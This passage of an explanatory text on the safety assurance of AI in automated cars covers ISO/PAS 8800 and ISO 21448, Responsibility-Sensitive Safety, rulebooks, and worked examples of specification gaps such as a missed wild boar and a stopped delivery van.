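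Hawkins's second requirement, that the detector shall "not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", is ambiguous. It presumably means that the detector must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of frames without one. But a tester could also read it as forbidding false detections only when they occur in more than 99 per cent of those frames, and so accept a detector that is wrong in 98 per cent of them. Even on the sensible reading, a detector processing ten frames a second could make a false detection every ten seconds on average. The rest of the system has to filter these out to keep the car from braking repeatedly for no reason.

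### Requirements for the data

Clause 11 applies the same approach to datasets. ISO describes a lifecycle of safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, and gives the most pages to the safety analysis. There, the team looks for dataset insufficiencies and their root causes, and checks whether each could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement. It then writes dataset requirements to prevent or mitigate them.

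Hawkins considers whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The car is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany and show 43 classes of traffic sign. The team removes signs that do not apply in Britain. It uses only some of the many images of speed limit signs, so that they do not dominate the training. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife are rare, so the team merges them into a single class.

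The merger balances the dataset, but the detector can no longer distinguish a warning about deer from a warning about ducks. That is harmless if the car responds to both in the same way, but the data team cannot settle this alone, because it depends on what the vehicle is supposed to do. Removing German signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Hawkins requires equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, so comparing the dataset with the regulations would reveal any missing class, while counting the classes already in the dataset would not.

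Completeness requires many images. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, and requires images of every viable combination. If all 1,728 combinations were viable, one image of each for all 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset contains. Many combinations are impossible or can be simulated, but somebody has to decide which ones matter. The list also leaves out any factor that nobody thought of.

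In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) find that existing work rarely shows how to turn the desired properties of a dataset into measurable requirements. They describe a "data flywheel", in which developers find wrong predictions or labels while a system is in use, correct the labels, retrain the model and release it again. This can add objects that the original requirements left out, but only if something flags the prediction as wrong. A driver braking hard for an animal provides such a flag, but there may be none if the animal leaves the road before anyone needs to brake.

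### An animal that nobody specified

UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed in ISO/PAS* (2025) gives the example of a training set that lacks a class of animal because the specification was insufficient. When that animal appears on the road, the model misses or misclassifies it. A car driving itself on a country road at night might, for instance, fail to recognize a wild boar.

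The boar's presence is the triggering condition. The camera's model does not detect it, which is an output insufficiency. The radar receives an echo, but the software that combines the sensors discards it because there is no matching detection from the camera. The car does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. The following table traces the omission back through the project.

| Level | What was insufficient | Who could have noticed |
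|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The list of objects for which the car must brake does not include boar | Safety analysts, from accident records or wildlife warning signs |
| Surrounding system | The car ignores radar echoes that the camera has not confirmed | System architects, by asking what happens when the camera misses something |
| AI system | The safety requirements and input space repeat the vehicle's list | Requirements engineers, by comparing the list with real roads |
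| Dataset | There is no boar class and there are no images of boar | Data collectors, by recording at night in wooded areas |
| Model | It does not recognise an unfamiliar animal as an obstacle | Developers, by trying objects outside the training classes |
| Verification | The test images follow the same list | Independent testers, by asking foresters or road authorities |

Each team may have followed its instructions. The dataset requirements all trace to AI safety requirements, which trace to the vehicle's specification. Traceability can expose a requirement that nobody implemented or that has no justification, but not one that nobody wrote. The dataset safety analysis misses the gap too, because it looks for data problems that could violate an AI safety requirement, and no such requirement mentions boar. Somebody has to identify the missing requirement using knowledge from outside the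 documents.

A labeller could be that person. If the cameras had recorded a boar, the labeller would see an animal with no matching label and might be the first person on the project to think about boar. If the instructions provide a category for unknown objects and a way to report them, the project can correct the omission before the car goes on sale. Without these, the labeller leaves the boar unmarked, and training may then teach the detector to treat boar as background.

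The classification would change if the vehicle's specification required the car to brake for *any* obstacle taller than 30 centimetres. This requirement would adequately cover the boar. The missing images would still be a dataset insufficiency, but they would lead to a performance insufficiency in the model, and the 50 boar images in the earlier calculation would count as 50 failures. The drawback of the broader requirement is that the car would also brake for empty cardboard boxes, but whoever wrote it would not have to think of every animal in advance.

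### The assurance argument

ISO aims to help each project build its own assurance argument, a reasoned and auditable case that its AI elements are safe. Annex B gives an example structure. The August 2024 draft contains a pattern for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It also has what ISO calls assurance claim points, where the team justifies its confidence in an assumption, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence in the argument.

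Burton describes what such evidence could consist of. A team can measure the failure rate directly and test for particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to small changes in an image. It can also show how many of the remaining errors the system catches in operation, and document design measures such as better training data. Burton expects no single category to be convincing by itself, but expects a good combination to minimize the "leap of faith" from the evidence to the real failure rate.

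Hawkins builds the argument in stages as the work proceeds. For the final tests, people who did not develop the model assemble a separate dataset, with extra images at the extremes of each condition. On experts' advice, they add combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems found difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale the testers used. If the car will drive in thicker fog than this, the team has to improve the model or renegotiate its requirements.

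For the car that encountered the boar, the argument would rest on the assumption that the list of objects was complete. If the team attached an assurance claim point to that assumption, it would have to explain how it had compiled the list. A reviewer might then ask whether anyone had consulted wildlife accident records. Everyone might still overlook boar, but the assumption would be written down, so a reviewer could challenge it.

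### Two published applications

In the first application, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in extreme cases go into thermal runaway, where the heating sustains itself. The system has no complex sensors such as cameras, so the researchers needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

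Adding a simple conventional monitor, or safety cage, divided the work between two standards. The monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. The monitor can take on all the safety requirements only if it can intervene in every kind of failure; otherwise, some remain with the network.

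Skoglund and colleagues then tested how the network reacts to corrupted inputs. They fixed one bit of an existing trained network's voltage, current or temperature data at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. They repeated this for 62 bit positions, for a total of 372 combinations of input, position and value. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current and temperature. However, when they fixed bits at 0, temperature was the most corrupted input but changed the estimate least, which an engineer could not have predicted from the inputs alone.

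The experiment is good evidence that faulty inputs can badly distort the estimate. The researchers leave testing the monitor to future work and do not look for gaps in the specification, but their study may contain two. First, the training data consist of six discharge cycles, although the danger is overcharging. The researchers believe that their results also illustrate what happens in cycles with charging, but they did not test this. Second, neither of their error measures distinguishes estimates that are too high from estimates that are too low. The researchers associate the most severe hazard with estimates that are too low, so a network could improve on both measures while becoming more dangerous.

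The second application is hands-off motorway driving with a supervising driver. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a car on an ordinary road close to a motorway. The software wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car may then compute a wrong path, leave its lane and hit something.

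In their ISO 26262 analysis, they assigned this hazard to ordinary quality management, with no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. In their ISO 21448 analysis, they found that the hazard could cause severe injuries and that a driver might fail to control it, so they had to evaluate the remaining risk. For the example, they assumed this risk was too high. They started from a general requirement to use diverse sensing to keep the feature within its ODD, and derived nine requirements for the AI software from a safety analysis, known sensor weaknesses, measures inside and outside the car, and desired properties such as robustness.

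One requirement is that the software correctly decide whether the car is inside the ODD at least 99 per cent of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. Another is that it calculate its confidence at least five times a second and request a safe state if the value drops below 0.80. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept and took no measurements.

The numbers need more work before anyone uses them. If the software also classifies the car's position five times a second, it does so 180,000 times in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 per cent would allow 1,800 errors in that time, but the other limit allows only one, so the 99 per cent figure would add nothing. A more serious problem is that none of the nine requirements refers to a road running close to a motorway, the situation that started the analysis, so a team could meet all of them with test data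 that contain no such road. The researchers say their list is not exhaustive, and a requirement covering such roads would be a sensible first addition.

### What ISO leaves to others

ISO states in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that detailed requirements for the process or the product are not possible because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly. The document therefore specifies what a team's argument has to address, but not which error rate is low enough or how many images the team needs. Hazard and risk analysis is also outside its scope and is left to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific documents such as ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving systems. In the boar example, the analysis most likely to reveal the omission therefore takes place under another standard.

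Werling and colleagues, writing about BMW's level 3 system, object to this division of labour. In their view, ISO/PAS 8800 rests on the assumption that somebody has already divided the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for the AI element, such as error rates. It relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for this, but they find that ISO 21448 only suggests such a division for level 3 and above, and is vague about how to do it. An AI team could then follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still work towards an arbitrary target.

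Hawkins's example supports the objection because it starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs, which an earlier analysis is supposed to have provided. The objection is weaker for driver assistance. Werling and colleagues themselves accept that a supervising driver can handle many failures at levels 0 to 2, so a team can often set a target for the whole vehicle and check it on the road.

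Abbaspour and colleagues come closest to answering this objection, although they do not discuss it. They propose giving each AI requirement a measurable value, estimating the resulting risk from tests, and comparing it with a target for the vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the team tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and tests again. The initial division of risk then matters less, because the team can correct it.

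By the researchers' own figures, one false classification in ten hours at 100 km/h is one in 1,000 kilometres, a thousand times as frequent as the target for undesired events. The requirement is therefore strict enough only if at most one false classification in a thousand leads to an undesired event, which the loop has to establish. That proportion depends on how often drivers accept the offer, what the car then does and who else is on the road, and the researchers estimate none of these. The loop also measures risk only in the scenarios the team tests.

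On 2 June 2026, the international working group on AI safety began a technical report on measurement, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Better metrics would help teams check whether an AI element meets its target, but someone would still have to derive that target from the risk of the whole vehicle.

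## Why can the intended driving behaviour not simply be written down in full?

It is hard to write rules that produce behaviour people would accept on a real road, because much of what they want from a driver is vague, unstated or in dispute. A rule can cover every situation a car could meet, and "Stop if anything is in the way" comes close, but covering every situation doesn't make the resulting behaviour acceptable.

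The semantic gap is the difference between intended and specified behaviour. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace it to the unpredictability of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

### Where the gap comes from

City streets contain too many kinds of road user, doing too many things, for anyone to describe completely. They also change. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) expect people to adapt their behaviour to automated cars. For instance, if pedestrians learn that these cars always stop, more of them may step out in front of one, and a specification that was adequate at launch may become inadequate.

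The car itself is hard to predict because its sensors, software and users affect one another in ways that engineers cannot work out from the parts alone. Burton, Habli and colleagues argue that training a model on examples instead of writing out the behaviour only moves the problem, because the developers must then demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what they intended. Someone must also specify what the car does with outputs like those in their example, where a model puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83 per cent in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, although a human can barely tell the frames apart.

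The third source is easy to overlook because human drivers handle it so well. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a person who is asked to drive from York to London and will "fill in" the details of this loosely defined goal on the way, so nobody has had to write them down. At level 2, a supervising driver still fills in many of them. Level 4 has no such driver, so the specification has to cover even situations in which no completely safe option is left.

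Burton and Herd add that specification insufficiencies can come from competing objectives and from disagreement about how much residual risk is acceptable. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) give an example in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. As a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, its passengers may want it to stop only if it would otherwise hit somebody, while the pedestrians may want it to slow down early and respect their right of way. Better sensors or more data would not resolve this conflict. The manufacturer has to choose one behaviour for all the cars it sells, whereas human drivers each decide for themselves.

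### Passing a stopped van

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a street with one lane in each direction, separated by a solid line that drivers normally may not cross. The automated car behind the van cannot get past without crossing the line. *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a web page from the car-parts supplier Aptiv, mentions a double-parked truck as a reason to cross such a line. Aptiv says that when rules conflict, a car should behave just "as a safe human driver would", which is a fair statement of the intention but not one a programmer can implement.

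A first, very incomplete draft of the requirement might be: "If a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, the car may cross the solid line to pass it, provided the oncoming lane is clear."

| What the first draft leaves out | Why it looks obvious afterwards |
|---|---|
| The car must not overtake a queue at a red light | Vehicles in a queue are stationary too |
| How much of the oncoming lane must be clear | If passing takes 6 seconds, an oncoming car covers 83 metres at 50 km/h and 133 metres at 80 km/h |
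| What to do if a bend or the van itself hides the oncoming lane | A solid line often marks a place where drivers cannot see far ahead |
| Somebody may step out from in front of the van or open its door | Delivery drivers stop in order to get out |
| What to do if the van sets off while the car is beside it | Delivery vans do not stay long |
| There must be room to return to the lane | Another van may be standing in front of the first |
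| A motorcyclist may already be overtaking the car | Whoever is behind the car also wants to get past |
| How long to wait if the oncoming lane never clears | Busy streets can stay busy all day |

Engineers who draft a specification of driving behaviour probably drive themselves, and they leave some situations out partly because they would handle them without thinking. A reviewer who drives may also miss the omission, for example by reading "stationary vehicle" and picturing a parked van rather than a queue of traffic. The omission looks careless after an accident because the accident has shown which situation to ask about.

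Some of the omissions are hard to fill even once someone notices them. The car may have to cross the line slightly to see past the van and find out whether crossing is safe. Human drivers edge out slowly and are ready to pull back. A specification would have to state how far and how fast the car may edge out, and what it should do if a lorry appears. In the last row, no fact about the street determines whether the car should wait twenty seconds or five minutes.

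Even if each row had only two possible values, their combinations would give 256 versions of this one manoeuvre. Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* that specifying behaviour scenario by scenario is practically impossible. They add that such a list may overlook combinations in which the car cannot satisfy all its requirements at once. The main alternative is to write general rules that apply in every scenario.

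### A formula for following distance

The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They turned "keep a safe distance" into mathematics by asking what would happen if the vehicle in front suddenly braked as hard as it could. The car behind must be able to stop without hitting it, even if it was accelerating at that moment and took some time to respond. The minimum distance *d* is:

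*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the vehicle in front. The car behind accelerates at no more than *a* during its response time *ρ*, then brakes at *b* or harder. The vehicle in front brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds, the third its braking distance, and the last the distance the vehicle in front needs to stop. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

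Suppose both vehicles travel at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. Let *ρ* be 0.5 seconds, *a* 2 metres per second squared, *b* 4 and *B* 8. Then:

*d* = 13.9 + 0.25 + 103.5 − 48.2 ≈ 69 metres

The formula makes the developers' assumptions explicit, so that a regulator or a critic can dispute each one separately. It also shows how much depends on them:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
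|---|---|
| None | 69 m |
| The car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 35 m |
| The vehicle in front brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 53 m |
| The car behind takes 1 second to respond | 91 m |
| The vehicle in front hits a wall and stops dead | 118 m |

A developer who assumes slightly better brakes can halve the distance without breaking the rule. Keeping 118 metres on a busy motorway would be impractical, because other drivers would keep moving into the space. RSS therefore requires protection only against *reasonable* behaviour by others, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable.

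The formula also needs correct measurements. If the vehicle in front is travelling at 90 km/h and the car's sensors measure 100, the car calculates a distance of 69 metres when it needs 79. If the sensors miss the vehicle altogether, the car cannot apply the formula to it. As long as the formula's conditions hold, a car that keeps the distance will not run into the vehicle ahead. This guarantee is valuable, but it does not cover the performance insufficiencies of the sensors.

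Salem and colleagues describe the standard IEEE 2846 (2022) as a minimum set of assumptions about motion that developers must consider in safety models such as RSS. The standard leaves regulators and manufacturers to refine them, and Salem and colleagues find that it does not settle how the assumptions should depend on the ODD or on the car's intended behaviour. For example, a braking limit that is reasonable on a dry motorway may be a poor choice for a street with trams.

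RSS can help the car behind the van judge whether an oncoming vehicle is too close. It is less useful for deciding whether the car may cross the line at all. Collin and colleagues credit RSS with defining behaviour without fixing every detail of a scenario, but object that it offers no way to resolve conflicts between traffic laws or other requirements.

### Rules in order of priority

Rulebooks are an attempt to resolve such conflicts. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule scores every possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. The developers rank the rules. To compare two paths, the car starts with the most important rule and moves down the list until one path has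 a lower score.

The scores matter because a car must sometimes break a rule. If a speed-limit rule assigns a score of 0 to a car that never exceeds 45 km/h and 1 to any other, a car that has exceeded the limit once cannot improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed.

Collin and colleagues, who worked for a joint venture of Hyundai and Aptiv, apply the method to almost exactly the van problem. Their car meets a parked car beside a line it may not cross. They use three rules, in this order: keep clear of other objects, stay in the lane, and reach the goal in zero time. The last is impossible on purpose, so that a faster path always scores better. When the lane is wide, the car moves over and passes within it. When the lane is too narrow, it has three options:

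| Path | Keeps clear | Stays in lane | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the parked car | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Drive straight past | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move over the line | Yes | No | Yes |

Stopping ranks best because it breaks neither of the top two rules, so the car stays there for ever. Collin and colleagues point out that this follows logically from their specification. Developers who don't want this can change the order of the rules or the scores, for example by letting the car pass more closely at low speed.

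This small example is probably the best answer to why nobody simply writes the behaviour down in full. Collin and colleagues did write it down in full for their very simple roads, where the three rules rank any set of paths in any scenario. The result was complete and consistent, but it was not what most people would want.

Censi and colleagues prevented the endless stop by ranking a rule against remaining blocked at the top. They then compared two orders for the rules on clearance and lane-keeping, neither of which is mathematically preferable. The planned path crossed the line and left plenty of room when clearance came first, but stayed in the lane and passed close to the stationary vehicle when lane-keeping did.

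A repair to the rules can introduce a new mistake. Collin and colleagues suggest scoring the lane rule by the fraction of time the car spends outside its lane. Suppose a developer combines this with the rule against remaining blocked, and the car spends 6 seconds of a 12-second journey outside its lane to pass the van. The score is 50 per cent. If the car first waits behind the van for another 48 seconds, the score falls to 10 per cent, because it is now outside its lane for 6 seconds out of 60. Since the lane rule outranks the rule about time, the car would do better the longer it waited. Counting seconds instead of a fraction would solve this, but somebody would first have to notice the problem.

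The ranking can also determine who gets hurt. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues had the planner suddenly detect two vehicles 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 metres per second, with braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to slow down before the impact. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road, at a higher speed but without being at fault. Censi and colleagues say this second ranking captures the idea behind RSS.

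They do not think engineers should make such choices alone. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other groups of rules as open to discussion, and they want public debate and national regulation to settle the important priorities. Their production software for a limited area used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

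Rulebooks are attractive mainly because they still apply in a scenario nobody foresaw. The car follows the same priorities there as everywhere else, which seems much better than having no instructions. Salem and colleagues object that the right order of priorities depends on the situation. Later work lets the car switch between rulebooks, but developers then have to justify which rulebook belongs to which situation.

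Collin and colleagues also assume perfect information. They specify what the car should do if it knows everything relevant, and want an outside observer to be able to score a path without considering what the car could see. Under their three rules, a car that speeds past the van has done nothing wrong if nobody was standing behind it, though a careful driver would have slowed down in case somebody was. Developers could add a speed limit beside parked vehicles, but they would first have to think of the hidden pedestrian.

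### Making the assumptions visible

Other researchers have tried to translate traffic law directly into formal logic. Salem and colleagues criticise this approach because lawmakers often leave the rules vague on purpose. Turning "sufficient distance" into a number requires an assumption, and the finished formula does not show the reason for it.

Their own method uses two records. The first lists what the law, society and ethics demand of drivers in general, including demands that conflict. The second lists what the car should do in a particular scenario after the engineers have resolved the conflicts. The engineers also record the assumptions they made in moving from the first record to the second, such as that a person standing beside a pedestrian crossing intends to cross. They enter all this in an ontology, a structured vocabulary that software can reason about and check for contradictions.

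Salem and colleagues tried the method on two example scenarios under German law and found that writing down assumptions helped them identify and treat specification insufficiencies. That is plausible, since a reviewer can question a written assumption, for example by asking what happens if the person beside the crossing is only waiting for a friend. But two scenarios are little evidence of how well the method would work for a whole city, and the researchers acknowledge that scaling is a problem. The software can detect contradictions between requirements but not missing requirements.

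Nolte and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that method, want developers to specify behaviour in this way before they choose any technology. Developers first collect what the law and the people affected require, then describe uses, such as passing parked vehicles, and the scenarios within them. They derive the abilities the car needs from these, and only then look for faults and technical limits.

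The example of the pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles starts from an industry list that includes the ability to respond to vulnerable road users, and extends this ability to road users whom the car cannot see. If trained models handle perception and decisions, the training data must therefore contain labelled hidden areas. The AI team might never have found this requirement by studying its own model.

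One analysis of behaviour can arguably serve ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, because most of the work of deciding what is safe is the same whether a car's software consists of handwritten rules or a neural network. In both cases, for example, the car should slow down beside parked vans. The main difficulty is that how a car should behave depends partly on its capabilities. Censi and colleagues give the example of a speed limited by the computing power available for perception. A specification that ignores the technology may require the impossible, so developers have to revise it when they learn what their sensors can do. Nolte and colleagues call their approach a starting point, and say that researchers still need to work out how to turn safety targets for the whole car into targets for a trained model.

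### Can a causal model show that something is missing?

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) argues that developers have to close gaps in safety assurance before AI-based autonomous systems can match the integrity of conventional ones. For gaps in the requirements, Burton and Herd suggest that engineers study why a trained model might perform badly and derive from this the properties it must have. Engineers could examine the whole car's behaviour in the same way by drawing a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. For the van, an engineer might draw arrows to "collision with an oncoming car" from the oncoming car's speed, the distance the automated car can see, and the time it needs to pass the van. Another arrow would run from the possibility that the van sets off to the passing time. The engineer would then look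 for a requirement that blocks each route to the collision, or a reason why none is needed. The diagram would show that nothing in the first draft above deals with a van that sets off.

This improves on asking engineers whether they have thought of everything, because they can finish checking a diagram. It may also reveal a missing cause indirectly. If cars came close to colliding far more often than the diagram and its data predicted, the diagram would probably be missing something.

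But an engineer who never thought of the motorcyclist behind the car would not draw an arrow for that motorcyclist, so the rider could still be in danger even if every route in the diagram had a requirement.

### Does safety itself need a wider definition?

The car that waits behind the van forever will not hit anyone, but if it blocks an ambulance, somebody several streets away may die. Koopman and Widen argue that current definitions of safety cover such cases poorly because they focus on the risk of injury from particular hazards. They cite robotaxis that obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, often by standing still.

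One proposal is to treat safety as meeting a set of constraints. Keeping the overall risk low enough would normally be one of them. Others could cap the risk faced by a particular group or forbid the car from routinely breaking traffic law. The proposal also widens "loss" to include damage to property and harm to animals, the environment and society, and it counts patterns of losses as well as single events.

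In their strongest example, automated cars halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. A city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, would then have 50, 40 of them pedestrians. A developer required only to reduce deaths would have succeeded, but many people would not accept the result, because they also care about how the risk is distributed, which the specification left out.

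"Unreasonable risk" arguably covers this already, since ISO 26262 defines it by society's moral concepts. Koopman and Widen reply that a standard should state its meaning explicitly, and that companies mainly concerned with compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. Their prediction about how companies behave seems right.

The harder objection to Koopman and Widen's definition is that it makes the specification longer but gives no rule for when constraints conflict. Reducing total deaths and protecting pedestrians are both sensible constraints, yet in their own example a car cannot improve on one without failing the other. Developers would need something like a rulebook to rank them. Koopman and Widen also accept that some requirements are unknown in advance, such as those that courts will establish in future cases, and that designers cannot be expected to deal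 with every such risk before launch. Their definition therefore widens the known gap between specification and intention by including part of the intention that older definitions left out.

### What more writing can settle

More careful writing would fix much of the first draft about the van. Engineers already know that queues consist of stationary vehicles, that doors open and that a car needs room to return to its lane. Checklists, recorded assumptions and causal diagrams help them write this knowledge down, and are worth using even though none can show that the list is complete.

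Measurement can fill some of the remaining gaps. A team that does not know how fast drivers take a particular bend can measure it, but nobody yet knows how drivers will behave once half the cars on that street are automated. Burton and Herd describe the most severe kind of uncertainty as one that cannot be managed from within the system's own perspective and needs outside knowledge. For a missing requirement, that knowledge may come from a forester, a fire crew or an accident.

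How long the car should wait, how close it may pass, and whether it should accept a harder collision to avoid being at fault are value judgements. Engineers can calculate the consequences of each answer, but if they write one into the specification without consulting anyone, they make that judgement for everyone else on the road.

Developers can also reduce the gap by limiting what the car is designed to do. Burton, Habli and colleagues describe level 3 systems that work only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking. A car that never overtakes needs no rule for crossing a solid line, but it still needs one for what to do when it comes up behind a broken-down van.

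## How is the search for unknown hazardous scenarios meant to work?

Developers who cannot fully specify the intended behaviour can still look for places where the specification goes wrong. ISO 21448 organises this search as a loop in which a team analyses the design, tests it, and changes it when it finds a danger. The team may stop when it can argue that the remaining risk is low enough, even if some hazardous scenarios are still unknown.

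### Four areas

ISO sorts scenarios by whether they make this particular car behave hazardously and whether its developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2 but doesn't make the car any safer. The team has to change the car, or how people may use it, to move the scenario into Area 1. In the 2019 version, ISO expected Areas 2 and 3 to shrink and Area 1 to grow during development, and mentioned Area 4 only for completeness. Test fleets probably still spend much of their time in Area 4, in situations that nobody had listed but that turn out to be harmless.

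The 2019 version called for an argument that Areas 2 and 3 are "sufficiently small". In the 2022 version, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, and the team has to argue that the residual risk is sufficiently low.

The number of scenarios in Area 3 can be a poor guide to the risk they pose. Suppose the area contains 1,000 scenarios that a car meets once in a billion kilometres each, and one that it meets once every 100,000 kilometres, all equally harmful. Finding and fixing the 1,000 rare scenarios would almost empty the area but remove only 9 per cent of the risk, because the common one accounts for the other 91 per cent.

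Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*) object that ISO lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. They accept that no set of test scenarios can cover the whole real world, yet consider completeness essential for calculating residual risk. The difficulty is real but perhaps smaller than they suggest, because a team can estimate how often its cars run into missing scenarios without listing them, provided its test driving resembles what customers will do.

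### From clause to clause

Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 describe the loop:

| Clause | What the team does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Specification and design | Describes the function, its ODD, the system and its known limits | A description to analyse |
| 6. Hazards | Works out how the car's behaviour could hurt somebody, whatever the cause | Hazardous behaviours and acceptance criteria |
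| 7. Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Looks for causes in the design and on the road | Known hazardous scenarios, and a judgement on whether the car's response is acceptable |
| 8. Modification | Chooses remedies | An updated specification, which goes back to clause 5 |
| 9. Test strategy | Chooses test methods and validation targets | A plan for clauses 10 and 11 |
| 10. Known scenarios | Tests sensing, planning, actuation and the whole car | An evaluation of the risk from Area 2 |
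| 11. Unknown scenarios | Explores, for example with long drives or randomly varied simulations | New discoveries, and an evaluation of the risk from Area 3 |
| 12. Release | Reviews the evidence and builds the safety argument | A recommendation on release |
| 13. Operation | Monitors cars in customers' hands | Problems from the field, which go back into the loop |

According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a team goes to clause 8 whenever analysis or testing shows that the risk fails its acceptance criterion. A hazardous behaviour can also leave the process early, at clause 6, if the people involved can generally control the hazards it causes or if no harm would result. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, note that the hazard analysis is not limited to the ODD. That seems sensible, since some drivers will switch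 a function on outside its ODD.

Putze and colleagues think clause 6 is too crude. Under ISO 26262, a team grades severity, controllability and exposure (how often a car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt somebody). Under clause 6, the team checks only whether severity or controllability is zero. Keeping every other hazard is cautious, but a hazard rated zero because it is "controllable in general" can still occasionally hurt somebody, and the team would drop it before looking for its causes.

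### A polished tanker at low sun

Suppose a manufacturer is developing a level 2 motorway assistant with a camera and a radar. The specification requires the car to brake at up to 6 metres per second squared for anything that enters its lane. The car may brake based on the camera alone, because the radar sometimes misses pedestrians and animals. Under clause 6, the team lists unnecessary hard braking as a hazardous behaviour, since a vehicle behind could hit the car.

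For clause 7, ISO suggested in 2019 that teams work both from the known limits of components to scenarios that expose them and from road conditions to the limits they might expose. The team therefore lists low sun shining into the camera, but it does not list reflections in other vehicles. The car handles everything on the list acceptably and passes its tests of known scenarios.

Then, on a long drive one winter morning, a test car overtakes a polished steel tanker. The sun is low, and the side of the tanker reflects a car two lanes away. The camera's model classifies the reflection as a vehicle moving into the lane, and the test car brakes hard for a second, with nobody behind it. The test driver reports the incident, and once the engineers understand it, the scenario is in Area 2.

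Engineers still have to decide how broadly to define a hazardous scenario they have found. If they record only "steel tanker", chrome buses and mirrored vans stay in Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, although the same weakness would probably affect them. Recording "reflections" instead creates much more work but may prevent several other incidents that nobody has encountered yet.

Teams also need to know how often the braking could hurt somebody. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that ISO distinguishes the chance of meeting a triggering condition from the chance of being in a scenario where the hazard can do harm, and requires teams to allow for any dependence between the two. In winter, for example, low sun coincides with the rush hour. Suppose another vehicle follows closely for 20 per cent of all motorway driving but for 60 per cent of driving at that hour. A team that multiplies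 the frequency of reflections by 20 per cent instead of 60 per cent underestimates the risk by a factor of three.

Passing clause 7 takes more than a low average. According to Putze and colleagues, the team must also know of no scenario that could put specific road users at unreasonable risk. For example, someone who commutes past a tanker depot could meet this reflection on every clear winter morning. The 2019 version had a similar condition, with the example of a structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake too hard.

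### Four kinds of remedy

ISO groups the remedies in clause 8 of the 2022 text under four headings. All of them could apply to the tanker, with different effects on the specification:

| Remedy | For the tanker | What changes in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the system | Train the camera's model on reflections | Requirements for a part or its data; the car's required behaviour can stay the same |
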